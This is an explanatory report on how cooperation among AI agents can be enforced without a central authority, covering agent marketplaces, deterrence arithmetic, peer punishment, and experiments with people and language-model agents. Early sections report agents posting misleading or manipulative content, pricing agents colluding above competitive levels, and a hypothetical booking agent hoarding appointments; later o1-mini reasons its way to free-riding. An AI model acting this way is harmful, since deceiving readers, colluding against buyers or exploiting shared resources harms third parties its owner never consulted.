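# Enforcing cooperation among AI agents without a central authority, and whom the sanctions harm

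## What has to be enforced, and who is affected

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as posting, buying, booking or writing code, with little human supervision. Enforcing cooperation among such agents means making them keep common rules that each could gain by breaking. Merchants, fishing villages and states have faced the same problem, and economists and legal scholars have studied it for decades. It arises again with AI agents because many people and firms run them, the agents meet on shared platforms and markets, and often no single body has authority over all of them.

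Much of the misconduct is mundane. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gathers cases from earlier work in which marketing agents learned to post misleading content because it won engagement, pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and agents posted manipulative content to collect upvotes from other agents. Each of these agents served the goal its owner gave it and harmed someone else in the process.

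In this report, a *rule* is a standard of conduct that the parties expect every agent to follow. The usual term in the technical literature is "norm", which *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines in much the same way. *Defection* is breaking a rule for private gain in a way that harms the group. A *sanction* is any harm that somebody imposes on an agent or its operator because the agent defected. (The 2016 paper also counts rewards as sanctions, but this report uses the narrower, everyday sense.) An agent's *operator* is the person or firm that runs it and is responsible for it, and its *clients* are the people who depend on its service. A *bystander* is a person or agent that broke no rule but suffers part of the harm from a sanction.

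### Where a common authority is missing

Agent marketplaces are the clearest case. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) observe in *AgentReputation* that markets where agents sell debugging, software patches and security audits often run without central oversight. One protocol that supports such markets, ERC-8004, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has three public registries, one for agents' identities, one for clients' ratings and one for independent checks of agents' work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the identity registries on three blockchains held more than 170,000 agents by mid-May. Only 3 to 15 percent of the registrations, depending on the chain, came with a valid file and a service that responded. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three chains.

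The protocol deliberately has no central authority. Its purpose is to let strangers trade without a central intermediary, so anyone may register. There is also no official score. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that different marketplaces may weigh the same public feedback differently. A cheated buyer can leave a bad rating, but the consequences for the cheat depend on how each later buyer interprets that rating.

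Social platforms for agents look more orderly because somebody owns them. Moltbook, a Reddit-style network where AI agents post and vote while humans watch, opened in late January 2026, and Meta confirmed in March that it had bought it. By then the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, but De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count roughly 185,000 active ones in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. The owner has power over accounts. When a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million agent keys, Moltbook reset all of them, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

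That power applies only on the site itself. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools and post on Moltbook on the side, so a banned agent can keep working everywhere else. Linking an account to a human operator is also optional. Since March, Moltbook's terms have made users fully responsible for what their agents do, as Digital Today reported, but this rule is of limited use when nobody knows whose agent it is.

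Shared research libraries are the newest of these settings. *AgentRxiv* (2025) presents a preprint server where separate autonomous laboratories upload their findings and retrieve one another's. The common resource is the literature. A laboratory that uploads careless or invented results saves itself effort, but every laboratory that builds on them loses time. Whoever runs the central server could delete a bad paper but does not run the laboratories. *aiXiv* (2025) describes a critical lack of infrastructure for evaluating what research agents produce and fitting it into the wider scientific community.

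Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare AI agents to a fishing fleet. A radio call tells a hundred boats to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, so it is unclear how many will turn back next time. Bariach and Law write that AI agents will soon face this problem with "no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep anyone in line". That overstates the situation in 2026, since ERC-8004 stores reputations (of doubtful quality) and Moltbook can shut accounts, but no body exists whose decisions bind an agent wherever it goes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party with access to the state of the entire system.

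### Ten agents and a common pot

A small example shows why breaking the rule is tempting. Ten agents, each with a different operator, have 10 units each, which may stand for money, computing time or effort. The rule requires every agent to put its 10 units into a common pot. The pot triples, and all ten agents share it equally, whether or not they contributed.

If all ten agents contribute, the pot grows from 100 units to 300 and each agent ends with 30. If one agent keeps its 10 units, the pot grows from 90 to 270 and each share is 27. The defector ends with 37 units, 7 more than if it had contributed. The other nine agents each end with 3 fewer, a joint loss of 27, so the group as a whole has 20 fewer units.

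The gain of 7 does not depend on what the others do. A unit in the pot becomes 3 units, of which the agent that paid it gets back 0.3. Paying in therefore costs an agent 0.7 per unit, or 7 for all ten units, while the other nine agents together gain 2.7 per unit. With *k* defectors, each contributor ends with 3 × (10 − *k*) and each defector with 10 more than that:

| Defectors | Each contributor ends with | Each defector ends with | All ten together |
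|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | – | 300 |
| 1 | 27 | 37 | 280 |
| 3 | 21 | 31 | 240 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 220 |
| 7 | 9 | 19 | 160 |
| 10 | – | 10 | 100 |

With up to three defectors, each defector ends up with more than the 30 it would have had under full cooperation. With four or more, even the defectors end up with less than 30, but none has a reason to resume contributing, because doing so would still leave it 7 worse off. With seven defectors, a contributor ends up with less than it started with. Economists call this a public goods game, and without some outside pressure, the incentives lead every agent to defect, as in the last row.

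Real settings differ from it in ways that matter for enforcement. In one of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that holds 3,000 fish. Overfishing leaves a smaller stock to regrow from, so it harms later rounds and can end the fishery for everyone. In their simulated social media market, agents compete for a limited number of votes. A deceptive advertisement takes votes from rival agents and also misleads readers, who get no share of any pot and have no say in the game.

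Pricing agents are a harder case. When sellers' agents all keep their prices high, they are cooperating with one another, and an agent that undercuts them counts as a defector within that group, even though buyers benefit. A good enforcement scheme would work as well for a cartel as for a fishery, so anyone evaluating a scheme has to ask whom its rule protects before asking how well it enforces that rule.

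### The four jobs in any scheme

Enforcing any rule involves four separate jobs: noticing a violation, judging it, imposing the sanction, and bearing the burden of imposing it. Suppose the ten agents can see only the size of the pot. When it comes to 270 instead of 300, the contributors know that one agent held back its units but not which one, so they have noticed a violation but cannot judge anyone for it. If individual payments are public, the contributors can identify the agent, but they may still have to judge, for example, whether it kept its units on purpose or crashed before it could pay.

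Computer scientists who write rule-following software make similar distinctions. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with five roles. These are a Detector, an Evaluator that decides whether an action broke a rule and which sanction fits, an Executor that applies the sanction, a Controller that checks whether past sanctions worked, and a Legislator that revises the rules. None of these roles covers whom the sanctions harm.

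Their toy program shows why that omission matters. An agent named alice has three seconds to complete a task and owes a fine if it fails, unless it is in an emergency. The program determines whether alice owes the fine, and a second agent, bob, then has two seconds to collect it. If bob does nothing, the program calls for bob's removal from the system. Without that threat, an agent in bob's place would do best to follow the rule itself and leave the punishing to others, which is known as second-order free-riding.

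Some rules need none of this, because the software can make a violation impossible. Yan and colleagues call such rules regimented, as opposed to regulated ones, which an agent can break at the risk of a sanction. For example, ERC-8004's code rejects any rating that an agent's registered owner or operators submit about their own agent. But the code can only compare addresses, not identify who controls them, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 percent of the reviewers on Ethereum as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. Nor could the code distinguish an honest advertisement from a deceptive one, so rules of that kind still need someone to judge whether they have been broken.

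### Decentralisation as a matter of degree

Since the jobs are separate, a scheme can spread one of them across many agents and give another to a single body. In the simplest scheme that Ye and Steinhardt tested, any agent may report any other, and the platform removes every agent that is reported. The agents notice violations and the platform imposes the sanction. Nobody is separately responsible for judging reports, so in practice every accuser is also a judge, and a false report gets an agent removed just as a true one does.

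Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, study the opposite arrangement, in which a central institution judges conduct but leaves punishment to the participants. In their model, two buyers trade repeatedly with one seller, and nobody can fine or imprison the seller. An institution such as a merchant guild or a council of village elders only declares whether a delivery was wrongful. The buyers punish a wrongful delivery by refusing to buy for one period, so each also loses that period's trade.

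The model covers cases where a boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller from cheating, but a boycott by two is enough. Suppose the price is 10, an honest delivery costs the seller 6, and future sales count as much as present ones. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer boycotts, the seller loses one sale, worth 4 in profit, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 8, which is more than it saved. The buyers therefore have to act together to deter cheating. Without the guild they may not, because each has its own idea of what counts as a wrongful delivery. The guild's verdict gives them a common one. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds as historical cases of legal order without a central enforcer.

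Schemes for AI agents can divide the work similarly. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, teaching material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that governments could issue identities to agents, and that agents could then refuse to deal with any that lack an identity or have a history of bad behaviour. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes *Station*, a research environment with an archive that agents write for one another. One reviewer agent judges submitted papers, and each agent chooses which accepted papers to read and build on.

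Some systems advertised as having no central authority also contain central elements. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that many ways of making reputation systems practical amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undercuts the claim that users don't have to trust anyone. This is a fair objection to the advertising but a weaker one to the systems themselves, because a trusted authority that can judge but not punish is much less dangerous than one that can do both.

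Calling Moltbook "decentralised" doesn't explain who enforces its rules. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites earlier research that treats the site as having no centralised moderation. But according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian article that relays NBC News, the founder said at the launch that he had left his own AI agent, Clawd Clawderberg, to run the site, and that agent deletes spam and bans users. The site's communities also have moderators who enforce local rules. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that ordinary agents converge on a community's norms and enforce them across community boundaries. These accounts are compatible because they describe different enforcement jobs, done by different parties.

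### Who is affected

A program has no money of its own, so a fine on a defecting agent falls on its operator. Under ERC-8004, an agent's payment address is its owner's address unless the owner changes it. Removing an agent is less certain to hurt the operator. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of wallets on Ethereum own 58.5 percent of the registered agents, and an operator with hundreds of agents may hardly notice the loss of one. Agent identities are also transferable, so an operator can sell an agent together with its record, and a sanction for something that happened before the sale may fall on the buyer.

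Both the defection and the punishment can harm the other agents. In the ten-agent example, they lose 3 units each to the defector, and they may lose more by paying for the punishment or by giving up useful trade with the agent they punish. The agents' clients are also affected, as are the people the rule is meant to protect, who are the readers in the social media market and, in a fishery, everyone who will want fish next year.

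These groups can overlap. Suppose ten booking agents, each run by a different firm, find appointments for patients at the same group of clinics, and the rule is to book only the slots a patient will use. One agent reserves three slots for every patient, keeps the best, and cancels the others too late for anyone else to take them. Its patients get convenient times, but the calendar fills with appointments that nobody will attend. The patients of all ten agents then wait longer, including the offender's own patients the next time they need a doctor.

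Now the clinics stop accepting that agent's bookings. Its operator loses fees, and the patients it serves can't get appointments until they find another service, although they broke no rule and probably never knew about the extra slots. The rule was meant to protect these patients too. If each agent serves 100 patients, the rule protects 1,000 people, and the ban shuts out 100 of them.

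## How large a penalty must be, and who will pay to impose it

In the ten-agent example, an agent that keeps its 10 units gains 7. A sanction deters that agent only if the agent expects to lose more than 7. If punishment is certain, any fine above 7 is enough. Usually the defection might go unnoticed or unpunished, so the fine has to be larger.

### The smallest fine that deters

Call the gain from defecting *g*, the chance that someone punishes the defector *p*, and the fine *F*. The defector gains *g* for certain and loses *F* with probability *p*, so on average it ends up *g* − *pF* better off than if it had complied. Defection therefore stops paying when

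p × F > g

A fine deters a violation only if the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the gain. The economist Gary Becker made this deterrence condition the starting point of the economics of crime in 1968. If the gain is 7, the fine must exceed 14 when the chance of punishment is one in two, and 70 when it is one in ten.

The chance *p* depends on three of the four jobs in any scheme. Suppose the agents notice 80 percent of defections, identify the right culprit in 80 percent of those cases, and impose the fine in 80 percent of those. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half, so the fine must be nearly twice the gain even though every step works fairly well.

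The fine also has a ceiling, because an operator can't lose more than it has at stake. If it has 50 units at stake, *p* must be above 7/50, or 14 percent, for the fine to deter it. An operator that can abandon one agent and register another for almost nothing has little at stake, so no fine that anyone could collect will deter it.

The condition treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 80 as equal to an eight-in-ten chance of losing 10, since the average loss is 8 in both cases. Real operators may weigh the two differently. Evidence on this is limited. *Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, notes that most experiments have studied the chance of detection and the severity of the penalty separately.

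Several small fines can together deter a defector as a large one would. *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment* (Mahmoud, Miles and Luck, 2016) gives the example of a defector that gains 3 and has ten neighbours, each able to fine it only 0.5. A single fine is too small to deter it, but all ten total 5, which is more than it gained. This works only if most of the neighbours punish.

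### Why each agent waits for another to punish

An agent that punishes another may spend computing time gathering evidence, lose a trading partner or provoke retaliation. Suppose that all ten agents know who defected and that an agent can give up 2.5 to fine the defector 7.5. If one such fine makes the defector contribute in every remaining round, each of the nine cooperators then receives 30 per round instead of 27.

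With one round left, a cooperator that pays 2.5 to punish gains 3 and so nets 0.5, which means it would punish if no one else could. But there are nine cooperators, and each would rather another paid, because it would then keep the whole 3. This is second-order free-riding. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed such situations in 1985 and called them the volunteer's dilemma.

If the nine agents decide at the same moment and can't consult one another, none of them can count on any other. Game theorists look for an equilibrium in which every agent punishes with the same probability *q*. Let *N* be the number of cooperators, *c* the cost of punishing and *b* the benefit to each cooperator once somebody has punished. An agent that punishes ends up with *b* − *c*. An agent that waits gets *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 agents punishes. In equilibrium both choices must be worth the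 same, since otherwise every agent would switch to the better one:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − q)^(N − 1)]

This simplifies to (1 − q)^(N − 1) = c/b. The chance that all *N* agents wait is (1 − q)^N, and therefore

chance that nobody punishes = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

Here *N* is 9, *c* is 2.5 and *b* is 3 for each round that remains:

| Rounds left | Benefit to each cooperator | Chance that a given agent punishes | Chance that nobody punishes |
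|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2% | 81% |
| 2 | 6 | 10% | 37% |
| 5 | 15 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 30 | 27% | 6% |

Defectors are much more likely to be punished when many rounds remain, and slightly less likely when there are more witnesses. With ten rounds left, a defector would go unpunished 0.7 percent of the time in front of two cooperators and 6 percent of the time in front of nine, and the rate approaches *c*/*b*, or 8 percent, in a very large group. If any agent that punished would lose more than it gained, nobody punishes, even when the group's total gain would be many times that loss.

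The same lack of coordination also produces too much punishment. With ten rounds left, an average of 2.4 agents punish when one would be enough. Together they spend 6 units instead of 2.5, and the defector loses 18 instead of 7.5.

These percentages describe incentives but predict behaviour poorly. In laboratory versions of the dilemma, people tend to volunteer more often than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the agents are identical and cannot agree on who will punish. If the nine decide beforehand that agent 4 will punish, agent 4 still gains by doing so and the others can safely stay out. But agent 4 then bears the burden every time, which is one reason to give the job to a paid specialist or a common fund.

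### Punishing those who fail to punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed another remedy, which is for the group to also punish agents who leave the punishing to others. He called this rule a metanorm and tested it in two computer simulations, which Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

In the simpler simulation, 20 agents take turns at an opportunity to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. The chance that any given agent sees the defection varies from one opportunity to the next, and the would-be defector knows this chance before deciding. A witness can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Each agent has a boldness, which is the highest chance of being seen at which it will defect, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection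 it has seen. After every four rounds, the program copies the most successful agents twice, deletes the least successful and makes a few random changes to the agents' traits.

Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that cooperation would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this conclusion with 1,000 much longer runs. Punishing lowers vengeful agents' own scores, so they fall behind agents that see defection but don't punish it. As the vengeful agents die out, bolder agents begin to score higher.

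The other simulation adds a metanorm, which lets agents punish those that ignore a defection. If an agent sees a defection and does nothing, others may notice, and each of them can give up 2 points to make it lose 9. In all five of Axelrod's runs, the agents became vengeful and almost stopped defecting.

That success did not last when Galan and Izquierdo ran the same program 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run. The deterrence condition helps to explain why. If all 19 other agents are fully vengeful and all see a defection, the defector loses 171, so defecting for a gain of 3 brings an expected net loss once each of them has more than about a 2 percent chance of seeing it. The few defections that still occur are therefore ones that hardly any agent is likely to see. A witness that ignores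 one of these avoids the loss from punishing and runs almost no risk, because its own lapse is just as unlikely to be seen. Vengefulness slowly declines, and eventually bold agents can return.

Oddly, a stronger temptation to defect can protect the norm. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave agents more chances to catch those who failed to punish.

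The result also depends on very harsh penalties for bystanders who do nothing. In a single round an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. People may complain about a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they rarely complain as strongly about those who said nothing. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut both the size of these secondary fines and the payoff lost by imposing them to a tenth. It did so too under another plausible method of choosing which agents to copy. Nobody knows how many generations of the simulation correspond to a year on an agent platform, so the norm's early success may still be useful, but it is weak support for relying on metanorms alone.

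A more basic objection is that this remedy leads to an infinite regress. If agents must punish those who fail to punish, somebody must also punish those who neglect that duty, and so on. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, call this a key limitation of metanorms. Axelrod's simulation avoids the regress by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent can't punish defectors while sparing the agents that let them off.

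Researchers still dispute whether the assumption is necessary. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without it, but they didn't test this. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod's results and found no need to link the two kinds of punishment. It would be safer not to count on the link for AI agents with different operators, since each operator can program its agent to punish only defectors.

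Groups can also reward those who punish. Kendal, of Durham University, modelled this arrangement alongside Axelrod's and found that either can sustain a population in which everyone follows the norm and punishes violators. Each model also has a second stable outcome, and the population's initial mix determines which one it reaches. Rewards still leave a free-riding problem, because somebody has to provide them.

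Later simulation research has concentrated on reducing the burden of punishment by fitting it to the offender. In *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) explain that a fixed fine is hard to choose because it may be too small to deter, or so large that the group loses a useful member. In their approach, an agent raises the fine for habitual defectors and lowers it for agents that usually comply. Agents use the same method to set fines for those that fail to punish.

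The method requires punishers to know an agent's record. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents that provide services to one another across a network. Only the cheated customer can punish a provider, but the agents on the path between them can see whether the customer does so and fine it if it doesn't. Customers seldom met the same provider often enough to learn its record, so their fines stayed below the gain from cheating. Nearly all agents went on cheating, even though nearly all of them punished cheats. When the agents on the path shared what they knew about a provider, the fines rose above the gain and cheating fell sharply. The simulation assumes that agents tell the truth about one another.

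Punishers may also run out of resources. In the 2016 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, each agent has a fixed budget for punishment in every round. With a budget of 12 units and Axelrod's fixed fines, cooperation took hold when agents had up to 12 neighbours. It failed when they had more, because the agents used up their budgets on the first few offenders. When each agent instead divided its budget by its number of neighbours and then used more on those with worse records than average, cooperation took hold at every neighbourhood size tested. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, a budget of 4 units was enough, compared with at least 50 under fixed fines. However, the agents still have Axelrod's single vengefulness trait, so this method reduces the budget needed for punishment without resolving the regress objection.

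### Whether people pay to punish

Experiments show that many people will pay to punish others even when they have nothing to gain. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 money units per round, and every unit put in the common pot paid 0.4 units to each of the four. After seeing what the others had contributed, a student could pay to punish any of them, and each unit spent took 3 from the target. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two students met twice and a punisher couldn't profit from the target's better behaviour later.

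A purely selfish player would never punish under these conditions. Yet 84 percent of the students punished at least once in six rounds, and 34 percent punished more than five times. Most of the punishment came from people who had contributed more than average and fell on those who had contributed less. In the final round with punishment, 39 percent of the students contributed everything they had, while 59 percent contributed nothing in the final round without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishing largely to anger at free-riders. An AI agent may not have anything like that anger, so its readiness to punish would have to be tested separately.

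People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), with the same group size and payoffs, but they kept each group together for ten rounds. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Much of the difference came from people punishing others who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston but common in Athens and Muscat, and contributions tended to be lower where it was more common. Some of it looked like revenge by people who had been fined earlier.

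Punishing cooperators does more than waste money, because it weakens the reason to cooperate. If a cooperator also faces a chance *e* of paying the fine, an agent that changes from defecting to cooperating reduces its risk only from *p* to *e*. The deterrence condition becomes

(p − e) × F > g

If an agent gains 7 by defecting and defectors are punished half the time, the fine must exceed 14 to deter defection. If cooperators are also punished a quarter of the time, the fine must exceed 28, and if they are punished as often as defectors, no fine is large enough. Agent marketplaces may be prone to punishing cooperators because, as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, agents competing to be chosen as partners can use punishment to damage a rival's standing.

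A related weakness is that peer punishment often fails to make groups better off when the people punished can retaliate, according to *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025). Kamei and Tabero found the same limited effect in their own experiment, whether individuals or teams made the decisions. An agent that could fine others anonymously would be safer from revenge, but also harder to hold to account if it fined the wrong agent.

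Peer punishment can even enforce a harmful rule. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that contributing harmed the group, and found that punishment could still push people to contribute. The experiment resembles the pricing cartel, except that the group harmed its own members instead of outsiders.

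### Whether the gains cover the costs

Higher contributions do not by themselves make a group richer. In the laboratory games nobody receives the fine, so the group loses both what the punisher spends and what the target pays. In the ten-agent example, one fine takes 2.5 units from the punisher and 7.5 from the defector, a loss of 10 units to the group. The defector's return to contributing adds 20 units to the group's total in each later round, so the group recovers that loss within a round. If all nine cooperators punish at once, the group loses 90 units and needs five rounds to recover them. If the fines went into a common fund, the group would lose only the 22.5 units the punishers spend.

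In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues found that the option to punish made people cooperate more but did not raise average earnings. Their 104 participants played a repeated game in pairs, choosing each round to cooperate, defect or pay 1 to make the partner lose 4. Those who earned the most rarely punished. They tended to respond to a defection by withholding cooperation, which cost them less than punishing.

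*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, suggests that many such games end too soon to show these benefits. They had groups of three play a public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Punishment did not raise earnings over 10 rounds but did over 50, because people needed to punish less and less once cooperation was established and they continued to gain from cooperating.

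*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test so far. *Science* has since published the paper, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and the cost of punishing, and recruited 7,100 people to play 360 versions with and without punishment. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what people had.

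The effect on earnings was less favourable. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a further set of games, designed to check the results, they fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which might be due to chance. The effect varied widely within this further set. Punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version of the game and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

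The outcomes depended most on whether the players could talk to one another. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the data on communication in their statistical model, its error in predicting the outcomes rose by 60 percent, over three times as much as when they scrambled any other feature. They suggest that players who can talk may agree on what they expect of one another and on whom to punish, which would reduce both kinds of failure in the volunteer's dilemma, but they did not test this explanation directly.

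Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate. This qualifies the finding of Gächter, Renner and Sefton but does not refute it, because their longer games ran for 50 rounds, while Alsobay and colleagues tested at most 30.

The cost of imposing a punishment and its severity, by contrast, barely helped the model predict earnings. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, which concerns whether defection is profitable, and a heavier fine that deters more defectors also destroys more earnings when someone imposes it. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have missed a real effect.

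Dasgupta and Musolesi found a similar gap between cooperation and earnings in simulated reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. Punishment by third parties produced more cooperation than punishment by the agent directly affected, but populations that relied on direct punishment earned significantly more.

It is hard to predict whether a given scheme will leave a group better or worse off. Alsobay and colleagues asked 500 laypeople and 53 academics to predict the results of the new games. The academics did no better than the laypeople, and none of the 553 did as well as the statistical model. An operator or platform that wants to let agents fine one another should therefore first run the same tasks with and without fines and compare what everyone has left at the end.

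## What AI agents do when punishment is left to them

Language models learn from text written by people, many of whom will pay to punish a free-rider, but an agent built on such a model won't necessarily do the same. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by putting agents into games much like those economists run with students, in which a player can choose to spend its own tokens to fine another.

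### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members share it equally. The round then ends for one group, while members of the other can spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward adds one token to the recipient's earnings, and each token spent on a punishment takes away three.

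The agents can't talk to one another, and their labels change every round, so none of them can build a reputation. The prompts explain the rules without setting a goal. An agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if everyone contributes nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four conventional models with several of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering:

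| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
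| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The conventional models contributed between 69 and 94 percent of their tokens, and the reasoning models between 27 and 63 percent. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

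Llama agents gave far more rewards than punishments, but their earnings imply that they still punished roughly once per agent per round. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so it leaves the group's total unchanged. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. With Llama's average contribution and no punishment, each agent would have earned about 51 tokens per round. Agents actually earned about 47, and the difference of about four tokens is what one punishment destroys.

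GPT-4o punished almost nobody and earned the most, although it contributed less than the other conventional models. At high effort, o3-mini contributed nearly as much as GPT-4o but earned only 37 tokens, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, because its punishments destroyed more tokens than its contributions created. As in the experiments with people, a high contribution rate is therefore a poor measure of whether punishment left the group better off.

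Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee cooperation either. At medium effort, o3-mini joined it every time but contributed only about half its tokens. Agents built on o1-mini mostly stayed away. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that the other group could not enforce cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing there. Any scheme that agents or their operators may opt into could have the same problem, because those that intend to defect have the most reason to stay out. In the 2006 experiment, by contrast, people moved to the group with sanctions over time, including many who had avoided it at first.

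The comparison between conventional and reasoning models has limits. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one each. All the reasoning models came from one company, so something else in its training could explain the difference. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the two models kept their contrasting patterns. But the researchers ran the games in early 2025, and much newer models now power most agents.

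### Fines that failed to raise contributions

The agents in Guzman Piedrahita's game could reward as well as punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, removes the rewards. ("Level-k" refers to the number of steps a player reasons ahead about what others will do.) The draft uses the same game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran with students in 16 cities, with 20 tokens per round. A player can anonymously spend up to ten tokens to punish each of the others.

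The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Among people, the option to punish raises the average contribution in the final round by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Among the agents it lowered them slightly at every size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
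|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Part of the contrast with people comes from the games without punishment. In the St. Gallen sample that Teo used for comparison, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens each round, so punishment could help by preventing that decline. The agents' contributions stayed level or rose, but the largest model still ended at 8 tokens out of 20, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

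Many of the fines also fell on the wrong agents. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its fines at low contributors. Teo found little sign of revenge, which explains some of this behaviour in people. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no link to what it imposed in the next, and the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already punished high contributors in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. Teo treats these patterns as tentative because they changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt.

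Calling the fine a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points" made no consistent difference to contributions, so the harshness of the word does not explain why contributions fell. Teo attributes the fall to the economic cost of the sanctions.

The prompts suggest another explanation. Teo prints them in an appendix, and the contribution prompts list only past contributions and earnings, with no mention of the punishment stage that follows. If the agents in the punishment condition received these same prompts, they had no way to know that a low contribution might bring a fine, so the threat of a fine could not have deterred them, whatever its size.

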